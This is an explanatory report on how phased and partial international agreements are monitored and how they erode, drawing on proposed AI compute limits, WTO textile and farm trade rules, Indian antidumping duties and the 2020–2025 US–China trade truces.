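# Phased and partial agreements on AI compute and model access: how they are monitored and how they erode

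## What phased and partial agreements are, and how they lose force

A partial agreement limits some ways of achieving an end but not others. For example, two countries might cut tariffs on each other's steel without addressing customs paperwork. A phased agreement takes effect in stages, and its later stages often depend on how the earlier ones went. Many agreements are both partial and phased. Trade deals, naval treaties, nuclear arms limits, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and proposals for limiting artificial intelligence (AI) all have partial or phased terms.

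Phased and partial agreements can lose their effect while formally remaining in force. This erosion is harder to see than open collapse, because the parties may keep every promise and still end up roughly where they began. For example, a country may lower a tariff but then take months to issue import licences, or a navy may stop building the ships a treaty covers and build more of other types.

No treaty today limits the computing power used for AI, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes efforts to reach one as very early. The evidence on AI comes from controls that individual governments impose, voluntary understandings and unimplemented proposals. Agreements on goods and weapons have a much longer record.

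### Compute, model access and checking

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) includes chips, data centres and electricity in the term, and notes that a laboratory uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. A limit on training alone therefore leaves the laboratory with hardware it can use for other work, and for training again if the limit ends.

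Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A training run's size is its total FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A thousand chips that each do 10^15 operations a second, running at full speed for 100 days, perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A hundred such chips reach the same total in 1,000 days. Caps on total FLOP and on speed therefore restrict different developers. A developer with few chips can exceed the first by training for long enough, while staying far below the second. US export rules use a further measure of chip speed, total processing performance (TPP).

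*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a compute threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors must account for everything above it. Governments worry about what models can do, but compute serves as a proxy because chips can be counted and nobody has a definition of capability levels that holds up against developers who try to evade it. Finke accepts this proxy but acknowledges that a cap on training compute will not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models that fit under the cap.

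An agreement might also ration model access, which is permission to use a model, test it, or hold its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Access matters most for frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time. Owners can revoke some forms of access more easily than others. A company can cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights.

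Monitoring means gathering information about what a party does, and verification means judging from that information whether the party complies. For example, taking a satellite image of a large building with heavy cooling equipment is monitoring, and concluding from it that the building holds more chips than its owner declared is verification. States often watch one another with their own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call national technical means, and many arms treaties forbid the parties to interfere with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, has a similar rule for AI. It would also gather the great majority of AI chips into declared sites, where inspectors could confirm that the chips were present and either see what they were doing or confirm that they were switched off.

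Neither activity includes punishment. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds, but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions in response.

### Why states settle for part

The simplest reason is that some things are easier to count than others. A battleship in dry dock is hard to hide, but outsiders can't see an improvement in gunnery. In Gan's model of two rival powers, cooperation can last only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. A limit on something easy to see can meet this condition when a limit on something hidden does not, so negotiators who want any agreement at all will tend to limit what is easy to see.

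Inspection can also expose a state's secrets. According to Gan, Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger the party that provides it. Commercial secrets raise the same difficulty. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it was concerned about proprietary information.

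Limão and Tovar (2009) observe in *Policy Choice* that no international agreement binds every policy, and one explanation they cite is that each additional policy takes more work to negotiate. Their own theory adds a political motive. A government under pressure from a domestic industry may want a binding commitment on tariffs, because it can then concede less to the lobby for the same political support. The government still benefits if the industry turns to another form of protection that is less efficient and yields less. On this account, the signatories can accept the gap in the agreement from the start.

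A state will give up an ageing weapon or a tariff on goods it hardly makes before it gives up anything it relies on, so its early concessions are a poor guide to how much it will concede in the end.

### Why states proceed in stages, and where staging is weak

Stages let each side test the other before it concedes more. A party that starts by handing over a tenth of what it promised loses only that tenth if its partner cheats, rather than everything. The Stimson Center's *Phased Nuclear Disarmament and US Defense Policy* describes a plan with four phases. In the first, the United States and Russia would come down to 2,000 strategic weapons each. In the second, the five declared nuclear states would hold no more than several hundred each. All nuclear states would come down to no more than several dozen in the third phase and to none in the fourth.

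The last step of that plan involves the fewest warheads but is probably the hardest to take. Fifty hidden warheads change little when the other side has 2,000, but could be decisive when it has none. In a phased agreement, the easy concessions tend to come early and the dangerous or expensive ones late, which can weaken the incentive to finish. Suppose that in each stage a party gains 5 from its partner's concessions, and that it loses 2 from its own concession in the first stage and 6 in the second.

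| | Benefit | Cost | Net gain | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Second stage | 5 | 6 | −1 | 2 |

Finishing yields 2, which is better than having no agreement, but stopping after the first stage yields 3. The party can sign in good faith, fully carry out the first stage and still have no reason to continue. If its partner makes the second concession first, the party has a much stronger incentive to stop, because it could receive both benefits while making only its first-stage concession, for a total of 8.

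The party needs a reason from outside the second stage to complete it. A completion reward worth more than 1 would be enough. So would a credible threat to take back the first-stage benefit, as in a snapback, a procedure that restores lifted penalties without a new agreement. A party that stopped would then have borne a burden of 2 and kept no benefit, a result of −2 compared with 2 for finishing. Negotiators could also spread the burden evenly, at 4 per stage, so that each stage is worthwhile on its own, but a party whose partner cheats in the first stage would then lose 4 instead of 2. A lighter first stage reduces that loss but leaves a heavier burden for the last stage, and designers of phased agreements seem mostly to have chosen the lighter first stage. The importing countries that agreed in 1994 to dismantle their textile quotas over ten years left most of the quotas that mattered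 until the end.

An agreement can also start strict and loosen in stages. Finke imagines a cap on training compute that rises a step each time the parties meet a relaxation condition, meaning one that loosens or ends a limit once met. Because nobody yet knows how to write a good condition for AI, he suggests a two-stage agreement, with the restrictions in force from the start and the conditions for relaxing them drawn up during the first stage. Incentives are a problem here too, because companies that stand to profit from a higher cap will work to satisfy the condition whether or not the danger behind it has passed, and anyone who prefers the cap will work to keep the condition unmet.

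### How much of a concession comes back

Substitution means replacing a limited measure or weapon with an unlimited one that serves the same purpose. Where both have a common unit, its effect is a simple fraction. A country cuts a tariff by 10 percentage points and then lets its licensing office slow down, until the delays hold back imports as much as a 6-point tariff would. It has taken back 60% of its concession:

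share taken back = protection added by the unlimited measure ÷ protection removed by the agreement

At 0%, the agreement does everything it promised, and at 100%, trade is as restricted as it was before the agreement. The fraction leaves out the revenue a government loses when delays at port replace a tariff.

*Strategic Interaction among Nations* (Copeland, 1990) models partial agreements in trade. Governments first negotiate one trade barrier together, and each then sets a second, non-negotiable barrier on its own. Negotiation pushes them towards the second barrier, which is less efficient. The agreement still leaves them better off than they would be with no agreement, provided that the negotiated barrier was in use and the two barriers are not perfect substitutes.

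Studies have found that other trade barriers tend to rise when tariffs are limited or cut, though they disagree on how much. Limão and Tovar examined about 5,000 goods in Turkey, which had accepted tariff limits through the World Trade Organization and through its agreement with the European Union. The limits made other trade barriers more likely and more restrictive, but not by enough to cancel the tariff cuts. *Are Non-Tariff Measures and Tariffs Substitutes?* (Niu, Milner and colleagues, 2018) covered 80 economies and 4,949 products between 2003 and 2015, and expressed each country's non-tariff measures as the tariff that would have had the same effect. It followed the same product in the same country over time, and found that non-tariff barriers tended to rise after tariffs fell. A simple comparison across products would suggest that the two rise together, because products with high tariffs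 tend to have high non-tariff barriers too.

In their closing calculation, they assume a 10% tariff and non-tariff barriers equivalent to 40% for the products and countries with the strongest effect, and conclude that cutting the tariff by 1 percentage point raises non-tariff barriers by at least 0.8 of a point. This is probably too high, because it treats their coefficient of −0.2 as a ratio of percentage changes in the two rates, while the regressions use the logarithm of one plus each rate. In that form, the same coefficient gives 0.2 × 1.40 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.25 of a point. Non-tariff barriers therefore offset about a quarter of the tariff cut in the strongest groups, and less than a tenth with the full-sample coefficient of −0.07. These are averages over thousands of products, and the effect could be quite different for a single product with a determined lobby.

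Outside trade the common unit is often missing. No exchange rate converts cruisers into battleships, or better algorithms into chips, that everyone would accept.

### Five routes of erosion

Substitution is the best-studied way in which an agreement loses force. There are four others.

- Substitution: a party replaces what the agreement limits with something unlimited that does the same job.
- Designing to the threshold: a party builds a product that falls just below the line where the limit begins.
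- Reinterpretation: a party reads the old words in a new way, which permits what the others thought they had forbidden.
- Obsolescence: technical change puts the forbidden result within reach of those who stay inside the limit.
- Lapse or withdrawal: a duty ends on a date fixed in the text (a sunset clause), or a party uses its right to leave.

Lapse and withdrawal are borderline cases of erosion, since the text may end along with the duty. They are included here because single duties often expire while the rest of an agreement stays in force, and because one party can leave an agreement that the others keep.

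Most of the ways an agreement loses force are lawful. A country that has moved its trade protection into licensing can truthfully tell an inspector that it has stayed within its limits. So can a manufacturer whose new chip runs slightly below the permitted speed, as happened with US chip controls. Reinterpretation is less clearly lawful, because the parties then disagree about what counts as a breach. Better verification does little against any of these, because it checks conduct against the text, and the problems come from what the text leaves out.

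An agreement can become obsolete even if no party wants to evade it. Koopmanschap and Barten think dangerous capabilities will probably take less compute over time, so a fixed threshold would miss more and more actors who could violate the agreement. Gan finds a similar problem in a pause that both sides honour. Their stock of compute keeps growing while their models don't advance, so a breakout, a fast move to the forbidden capability, would take less time in the second year than in the first. This shortens the other side's response window, the time it has to act between detecting the breakout and being harmed by it.

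Exit clauses have received less thought than the limits themselves. Finke reviewed eight international agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty would have achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave.

### What to ask of an agreement

Wasil and colleagues compared five security arrangements by purpose, powers, governance, and what happened when a member did not comply. Partial and phased agreements call for slightly different questions: what the agreement limited, what it left unrestricted, who checked compliance, how soon anyone noticed a breach, and what followed.

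The second question matters most for substitution, because the restricted activity is likely to reappear in whatever the agreement leaves unrestricted. Whether detection is fast enough depends on how long a violator needs to profit from its violation. Detection within six months is fast enough if the violator needs five years, but too slow if it needs three months.

Two of the arrangements in that comparison handle inspection very differently. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors revealed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing inspectorate that can begin a challenge inspection within 12 hours of giving notice, and the state concerned may not refuse. Syria still used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. The consequence under the convention was the suspension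 of some of its membership rights and privileges.

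## Textile quotas and tariff cuts under the World Trade Organization

From 1974 to 1994, rich countries limited textile and clothing imports from poorer ones under the Multifibre Arrangement, in which each importer negotiated quotas with one exporter at a time. These quotas were an exception to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main rules for trade in goods, which ban most quotas. In the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), exporting countries demanded an end to the textile quotas. The resulting Agreement on Textiles and Clothing took effect with the WTO on 1 January 1995 and gave importers ten years to bring the whole sector under normal GATT rules.

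### A ten-year phase-out with most of the work at the end

In the agreement, "integration" meant moving a product to normal rules. As the WTO explains, an importer had to integrate products making up a set percentage of its 1990 textile and clothing imports at each stage, and any quota on a product ended when it was integrated. The remaining quotas had to grow faster at each stage. The formula multiplied a quota's old growth rate by 1.16 in the first stage, by a further 1.25 in the second, and by a further 1.27 in the third.

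| From 1 January | Share of 1990 import volume integrated | Running total | Yearly growth of a quota that used to grow by 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 16% | 16% | 6.96% |
| 1998 | 17% | 33% | 8.70% |
| 2002 | 18% | 51% | 11.05% |
| 2005 | 49% | 100% | quota ends |

Each of the first three stages had to include some yarns, some fabrics, some made-up goods such as bed linen, and some clothing. Within that rule, the importer chose what to release. The percentages applied to all the products listed in the agreement's annex, including many that importers had never restricted, such as parachutes and car seat belts.

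Suppose that 40 of every 100 tonnes an importer bought in 1990 were not under quota. It could meet the first two stages with 33 of those tonnes and use the other 7 towards the third. It would then have to lift quotas on only 11 of its 60 restricted tonnes during the ten years, and the other 49, or 82%, would stay under quota until the last day.

The United States and the European Union (EU) did much the same. They met the first stage almost entirely with goods they had no quotas on, and in later stages they favoured yarns, fabrics and minor items over the clothing that their manufacturers most wanted to protect. American quotas still had a large effect at the end. *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy*, a study of US imports, found that when the quotas were removed in 2005, prices of Chinese goods in the restricted categories fell by 38%, while prices of unrestricted Chinese goods and of goods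 from other countries changed little.

The faster growth rates helped exporters less than they might have because the formula multiplied each quota's existing rate, so those with the tightest limits gained least. A quota that used to grow by 6% a year grew by about 134% over the ten years, compared with 79% at the old rate. One that used to grow by 1% a year grew by only 16%, compared with 10%. China's quotas started with low growth rates, and they came under the agreement only when China joined the WTO in December 2001.

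Importers nevertheless finished on time. The WTO records that the agreement and every restriction under it ended on 1 January 2005. As in the two-stage example earlier, an importer had good reason to stop before the last stage, since nearly all of the political difficulty was still to come. But the agreement set an end date and ruled out any extension. Textile manufacturers in several countries campaigned in 2004 for more time, but governments could not have granted it without the consent of the exporters who had waited ten years. An importer that kept its quotas anyway would have clearly breached GATT. It's much easier to hold a government to a late concession when the concession takes effect automatically unless everyone agrees to stop it.

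### New limits on China in 2005

When China joined the WTO, it accepted a clause that let other members restrict its textile exports until the end of 2008 if those exports disrupted their markets. The clause was separate from the textile agreement, so it remained in force when that agreement ended.

Chinese exports rose sharply in early 2005. In May the United States used the clause to hold import growth in several kinds of clothing, including cotton trousers and knitted shirts, to 7.5% a year. In June the EU and China agreed to limit growth in ten categories to between 8% and 12.5% a year until the end of 2007. European retailers had already placed orders, imports reached some of the limits within weeks, and tens of millions of garments were stuck at European ports by August. The EU and China agreed to release them in September, partly by counting them against China's allowance for 2006.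 A wider agreement between the United States and China in November covered 21 groups of products from 2006 to 2008 and allowed growth of 10% to 15% in the first year, with higher rates later.

Within months of the phase-out, importers restricted trade again, but only in some products from China. These limits allowed trade to keep growing and expired on schedule. The phase-out in effect lasted until 2008 for China, but it ended in 2005 for countries such as Bangladesh, and the new limits gave them some protection from Chinese competition. Quotas were never the only barrier, and Hudson, Ethridge and Mutuc describe the trade that followed them as "still far short of free", because decades of managed trade had shaped both the industry and its rules.

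### Farm quotas turned into very high tariffs

The Uruguay Round's Agreement on Agriculture instead required governments to convert quotas and similar barriers into tariffs, a step known as tariffication, and then to cut the tariffs. Each new tariff was supposed to equal the gap between domestic and world prices in 1986 to 1988. Rich countries had to cut their farm tariffs by 36% on average over six years, and each tariff by at least 15%.

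Governments calculated the gaps themselves, and many inflated them through their choice of prices. The gaps were already large because world prices had been unusually low in the base years. Suppose a product costs $100 abroad and $180 at home, so that an 80% tariff would have the same effect as the quota. The government declares a gap of 150%, then makes the full 36% cut, which lowers the tariff to 96%. The import would still cost $196, more than the domestic product, so nobody would buy it.

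The average was easy to satisfy too, because it gave every tariff the same weight. A country with four tariffs could cut the three important ones by 15% and abolish the fourth, a 2% tariff on something it did not grow, and its average cut would be just over 36%. Canada's tariff on butter imported above a small quota started at 351% and fell by the minimum 15%, to about 299%. At that rate, butter that costs $2 abroad would cost about $8 after duty.

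Trading partners had only a short time in early 1994 to check these figures, and under its own terms, the document describing the method could not be used as the basis for a dispute. Once a government's list of tariffs became part of the treaty, the inflated number was its legal limit. Tariffication did guarantee small amounts of imports at lower tariffs, and it replaced a complicated mix of quotas and variable charges with published numbers that later negotiators could try to reduce. But for many protected products, trade changed very little in the first years.

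### Antidumping duties in India

Textiles and farm goods show how governments can shape the limits themselves to suit protected industries. Economists have also studied whether governments that actually cut tariffs replace them with other barriers, and have looked most closely at antidumping duties. An antidumping duty is an extra charge on imports that a foreign firm sells below its home price or its costs, when those imports injure a domestic industry. WTO rules permit these duties and also safeguards, which are temporary restrictions on imports that have risen suddenly.

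Bown and Tovar (2011), in *Trade liberalization, antidumping, and safeguards*, studied India, which cut its tariffs from 1991 as a condition of a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The import-weighted average tariff fell from 87% to 24.6% in six years. Indian industries had little say in the cuts because the IMF imposed them, with the largest cuts on the highest tariffs. This makes it easier to see how the industries responded. India had never used antidumping duties before 1992. Between then and 2004, it opened 380 investigations and imposed final measures in 295 of them. Industrial chemicals accounted for 214 of the investigations.

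Bown and Tovar tested whether the duties replaced the lost tariffs by fitting a standard political model to about 3,000 products. In the model, industries with a lobby get more protection when their output is large relative to imports and when buyers respond little to price. The model matched India's 1990 tariffs, with a coefficient of 0.120 on its main term (standard error 0.027). For the tariffs of 2000 to 2002, the coefficient was 0.074 (standard error 0.068), which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When they added antidumping duties to those tariffs, it rose to between 0.186 and 0.251, with standard errors below 0.1. They concluded that India had used antidumping to reverse at least part of its tariff reform. Protection had moved back towards the pattern the model predicts, although an industry with a lobby received less on average than a similar one had in 1990. The difference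 between the later estimates with and without antidumping is only suggestive, because their ranges of uncertainty overlap considerably.

The effect was much larger on the products with antidumping duties than across all products. On the products with duties, the average tariff was 32%, and the duties raised total protection to between 51% and 61%. Across all products, the average tariff had fallen from 81.7% in 1990 to 31.6%, and the duties raised average protection only to about 32.2%. By the measure introduced earlier, India took back a little over 1% of its concession overall. On the products with duties it took back up to 40% or 60%, and probably somewhat less, because their tariffs had started above the average.

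That overall figure understates the lost trade, because a simple average gives a rarely imported product the same weight as a major chemical. The manufactured products that India later investigated made up about 14% of its manufacturing imports in 1991. Bown and Tovar also cite Vandenbussche and Zanardi, who estimated from trade flows that India's antidumping policy reduced imports by about as much as its tariff cuts had raised them.

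India had an even simpler way to take back part of the cuts. When it joined the WTO, it promised tariff ceilings above the rates it was charging. Its weighted average tariff rose again to 38.5% by 2001–2002 without breaching them. India was lifting import quotas in the same years, so some of the increase probably replaced quotas, which is substitution in the opposite direction.

### Why other studies find less, or nothing

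Limão and Tovar's study of Turkey, described earlier, also found substitution, though only enough to offset part of the tariff cuts. Moore and Zanardi (2008), in *Trade Liberalization and Antidumping*, followed 29 developing and 7 developed countries from 1991 to 2002. They found that larger tariff cuts in a sector made a new antidumping investigation more likely in developing countries that used antidumping heavily, but had no significant effect in other developing countries or in developed ones. Among the heavy users, a tariff cut larger by one standard deviation raised the probability of an investigation by 32%, for example from 5% to 6.6%.

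These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Moore and Zanardi counted antidumping investigations, not the size of the duties. They also looked only at antidumping, and a government can protect an industry by tightening product standards or food safety rules instead. Beverelli, Boffa and Keck (2014), in *Trade Policy Substitution*, studied the complaints countries raise at the WTO about one another's rules. According to Niu and colleagues, they found that tariff cuts led to more complaints about health rules in both rich and developing countries, but to more complaints about technical standards only in rich ones. Rich countries that don't appear to have replaced tariffs with antidumping cases may therefore have used standards instead.

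Complaints are an imperfect measure, though. Orefice (2015), in *NTMs, Specific Trade Concerns and Tariff Reduction*, points out that a standard may only start to matter once the tariff falls. An exporter shut out by a 100% tariff has no reason to complain about a labelling rule. When the tariff drops to 10%, the same rule becomes the main obstacle, and the exporter complains even though the importing government hasn't changed the rule. Beverelli and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using new measures to estimate the effect.

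The choice of comparison can reverse the result, because products with high tariffs tend to have other high barriers as well. According to Niu and colleagues, a 2009 study by Kee and co-authors found that tariffs and other barriers rose together when it controlled only for differences between countries or only for differences between products. When it controlled for both, other barriers were higher where tariffs were lower, as expected if countries substitute one for the other. In their own data, Niu and colleagues found substitution in both rich and poor countries, and more of it where the Uruguay Round had cut tariffs by more than average.

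Studies disagree on whether rich or poor countries substitute more. A 2017 study by Ronen, which Niu and colleagues also review, found substitution mostly in developing economies. Kee and Xie (2024), in *Trade Policies Mix and Match*, used newer estimates and found more of it among high-income importers. They also found more for goods whose use harms other people, for example through pollution. Some of what economists count as substitution may therefore be ordinary regulation, since regulators have more reason to worry about car exhaust or the paint on toys when a lower tariff brings in many more cars or toys.

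Defenders of antidumping raise a different objection, calling it a safety valve that makes governments willing to cut tariffs because they know they can protect an industry in an emergency. If they are right, it would be misleading to count every antidumping duty as a concession taken back, since governments might have made a smaller concession or none without that option. Moore and Zanardi, in *Does antidumping use contribute to trade liberalization in developing countries?*, looked for this effect in 23 developing countries between 1988 and 2004 and did not find it. Bown and Tovar acknowledge that their results for India cannot settle the question.

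On balance, the evidence supports the view that governments replace the protection they give up with other barriers, such as standards, though usually only in part and mainly in industries with strong lobbies. The largest uncertainty is how much of the increase in standards was protectionist.

### What monitoring caught

The Textiles Monitoring Body, which had a chairman and ten members, supervised the WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing (ATC)*. Importers had 60 days to notify it of every quota they had inherited, including its size and growth rate. They also had to submit their lists of products for each stage. Exporting countries could therefore see early that the lists contained little of value to them, and they complained in the WTO's periodic reviews. The importers replied, correctly, that they had met the required percentages. The monitoring worked well, but it could not change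 which products the importers chose, because the agreement left that choice to them.

The body had a larger role when importers imposed new quotas under the agreement's safeguard, as the United States did in 1995 on underwear from Costa Rica. It decided by consensus. Its members found that the United States had not shown serious damage to its industry, but they could not agree on whether there was a threat of damage, so the quota stayed. Costa Rica then brought a formal dispute and won, but the ruling became final only in February 1997, the month before the quota was due to expire.

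Outside textiles, the WTO relies on governments to report their own antidumping cases, subsidies and new product standards. Countries report antidumping cases fairly reliably, since investigators have to notify the exporters, but many file their subsidy reports late or not at all. Members can question a new standard in committee, and the country that wrote it sometimes amends or delays it. These discussions require few resources and probably resolve more problems with standards than litigation does.

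WTO members also review each other's trade policy as a whole, every three years for the largest traders and less often for the rest. The reviews bring together measures that would otherwise be divided among several committees. However, members may not use them to enforce obligations, so the only consequence of a critical review is embarrassment.

Global Trade Alert is an independent project that the economist Simon Evenett and colleagues launched in 2009. Its staff search official sources for measures that help or harm foreign firms, rather than waiting for governments to report them. They include subsidies and purchasing rules that the WTO's regular reports leave out, so the project is the best placed of these monitors to notice when a government switches to an unexpected form of protection. But it counts measures, so a minor subsidy can count as much as a major one. Its totals for recent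 years are also too low at first and rise as staff find measures they had missed.

Only dispute settlement could oblige a government to withdraw a measure, and the penalty was limited to retaliation by the country that had complained. The process was slow and depended on a government bringing a case. India had opened more than 300 antidumping investigations by December 2003, when the EU brought the first formal challenge to its measures. Rulings usually applied only to the future, so a government could keep the benefit of several years of unlawful protection.

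Some rulings did undo substitution. Chile used a price band that raised its duties on some farm products when world prices fell, which resembled the variable charges that tariffication had abolished. The WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, ruled against the band in 2002 and against a revised version in 2007. A longer series of rulings concerned "zeroing", a method by which the United States inflated antidumping duties. If a foreign firm made one sale at $10 below its home price and one at $10 above, the average difference was zero. American officials counted the second difference as zero instead of letting it offset the first, and so found an average dumping margin of $5. After repeated defeats, the United States gave up most uses of the method between 2007 and 2012.

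The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body partly because of the zeroing rulings. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear a case. The body now has no judges, so a government that loses before a lower panel can stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing. India did this in January 2022, after a panel found that its support for sugar cane growers exceeded WTO limits. The EU, China and other members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but neither India nor the United States has joined them. Since blocking the appointments, the United States has preferred to negotiate purchase commitments directly with China.

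## The US–China trade truces, 2020 to 2026

The most ambitious of those purchase commitments was in the Phase One agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 2020 after 18 months of raising tariffs on each other. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at its 2017 rate. In return, the United States partly rolled back one of its four sets of tariffs. China also made promises on intellectual property, financial services and barriers to farm imports. Both governments expected to deal with China's industrial policy in a second phase, according to Covington's *U.S.-China "Phase One" Trade Deal* (2020).

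### A purchase target that China never came near

China's purchase target was $227.9 billion for 2020 and $274.5 billion for 2021, or $502.4 billion in all. Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, counted purchases of $288.8 billion, or 57% of the target. If China had kept buying at its 2017 level, it would have spent $302.4 billion over the two years, or 60% of the target. It bought $13.6 billion less than that, and so none of the extra $200 billion.

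People could see the shortfall coming without inspectors, because governments publish trade statistics every month. By the end of June 2020, China had bought 54% of what it should have bought by then. The agreement also set the extra purchases for 2021 more than 60% above those for 2020, so China, already behind, had even more to make up.

The pandemic explains part of the shortfall. Tourism and business travel fell by 90%, and China bought only 52% of the services it had promised. But car exports reached only 39% of their target partly because Tesla, BMW and others had moved production for Chinese customers out of the United States after the tariffs of 2018. Those exports did not recover when China lifted its retaliatory tariffs on cars in 2019. Aircraft exports reached 18% of their target, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had grounded the model. Energy exports reached 37%, and American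 producers had warned the administration in January 2020 that they lacked the capacity to meet the target. Farm exports came closest to their target, at 83%. Bown later told Semafor that the commitments were "completely unrealistic".

The promise also allowed China to substitute some American products for others. It excluded products that had made up 27% of American goods exports to China in 2017, and Bown found that exports of these did worse than exports of the products it covered. If a state-owned importer cancels a $1 billion order for an excluded product and buys $1 billion of soybeans instead, China moves closer to its target while total American exports stay the same. The target was also set in dollars, so rising prices helped China towards it without any increase in the quantity it bought. American export prices were 16% higher in October 2021 than in December 2019.

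### Each side its own judge

The agreement set up a dispute procedure without a neutral judge (Office of the US Trade Representative [USTR], 2020). A government with a complaint files an appeal with the other government's dispute office. Officials then discuss it at up to three levels, ending with the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier. If they still disagree, the complaining government may take whatever proportionate action it considers appropriate. The process takes about 90 days. A government can complain without naming the company concerned, which gives American firms some protection against Chinese reprisals.

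The ninety-day process is much faster than a WTO case, but only because no judge has to hear the evidence. *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020) calls the arrangement "unilateral" dispute resolution. A government that faces a penalty may not retaliate if the other side acted in good faith. If it thinks the other side acted in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the deal. A government that pursues a complaint to the end could therefore lose everything else in the deal, including, for the United States, Chinese concessions on farm rules that Bown thought worth keeping.

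Reason's *Trump's Trade Deal With China Was an Abject Failure* notes that Phase Two never came. Unlike the last stage of the textile phase-out, which took effect automatically, Phase Two had no agreed content or date, and the two sides would have had to negotiate it from scratch.

### Geneva and London: a truce with two readings

In April 2025 the two countries raised tariffs on each other again, until the American rate was 145% and the Chinese rate 125%. In Geneva on 12 May they agreed to cut the rates to 30% and 10%. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), they removed most of the increases but only suspended a further 24 percentage points on each side, for 90 days. China also promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The statement named the officials who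 would continue the talks but did not specify how either side would check compliance or settle a dispute.

On 4 April, China also introduced a licence requirement for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for products from smartphones to fighter jets, and China dominates their supply. The requirement applied to exports to every country, so China could argue that it was not a countermeasure against the United States. After Geneva, China suspended its restrictions on named American companies, according to the law firm White & Case, but exporters of rare earths still needed licences.

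A licence requirement is hard to challenge because the issuing government controls the pace of approvals. Suppose an American car maker orders 100 tonnes of magnets. Chinese officials approve 60 tonnes and ask for more documents about the rest. They have not refused anything, but the factory is 40 tonnes short. The buyer can count what arrives, but only the Chinese ministry knows whether the delay comes from a staff shortage or an instruction to go slow.

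The United States acted just as quickly in an area the joint statement did not cover. On 13 May, the day after the Geneva announcement, the Commerce Department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating American export controls. An earlier version had included their use "anywhere in the world". The department dropped those words, but this did not satisfy Beijing, according to The Star's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips* (2025). In late May, Washington also cut off sales of chip-design software to China, which CNN, in a report carried by KVIA, described as part of the US retaliation for the shortage of rare earths.

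Each government then accused the other of breaking the truce. On 30 May, Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" the agreement (Bodeen, *China slams U.S. for 'exacerbating the uncertainty'*, 2025). On 2 June, China's Commerce Ministry replied that China had kept its promises and that the United States had "seriously undermined" the Geneva consensus. The ministry objected to the chip guidance, the halt in software sales and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas (Beijing Review, *U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva*, 2025).

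The text gave somewhat more support to the American complaint, since China had promised to lift its non-tariff countermeasures and the licences dated from the period that promise covered. The United States had made no promise about export controls, and the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), said that "Other U.S. measures will remain in place". China was appealing to a wider understanding that neither side would escalate. The negotiators may well have had such an understanding, but it does not appear in the statement.

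Negotiators repaired the truce in London on 9 and 10 June. China agreed to review and approve applications to export rare earths, and in return the United States agreed to lift its restrictions on chip-design software, ethane and jet engines. Three software suppliers, Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys, soon announced that they could sell to China again. But HSF Kramer, another law firm, found it unclear what changes the deal required to American export controls in general. In August the two governments extended the tariff suspension for another 90 days, to 10 November.

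### The affiliates rule and the Busan deal

The US Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended it to automatically cover any firm at least 50% owned by one or more listed firms. Previously, a listed company could set up a subsidiary and buy through it until American officials found and listed the subsidiary too. Under the new rule, a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another would face the same restrictions as its owners. The headline of Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025) puts the number of Chinese firms affected at 20,000.

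Officials in Washington could accurately present the rule as better enforcement of an old control, but Beijing was also right to see it as a large new restriction in the middle of a truce. The rule also had an ownership threshold, so a parent company could take its subsidiary outside the automatic restriction by reducing its stake to 49%.

China announced much wider controls on rare earths and related products on 9 October, and Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed to a one-year truce. The two governments announced the terms separately, the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) and China's Commerce Ministry in a statement that Xinhua's *China unveils outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade talks in Kuala Lumpur* (2025) and China Services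 Info reported.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | The US takes 10 points off its fentanyl tariffs and keeps its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026 | The US cancels a 10% fentanyl tariff and suspends 24 points of reciprocal tariffs for another year |
| Affiliates rule | The US suspends it for one year | The same |
| Rare earths | China suspends its October controls and issues general licences, amounting to "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023 | China halts its October controls |
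| Farm goods | China buys at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years | The two sides agree to expand farm trade |

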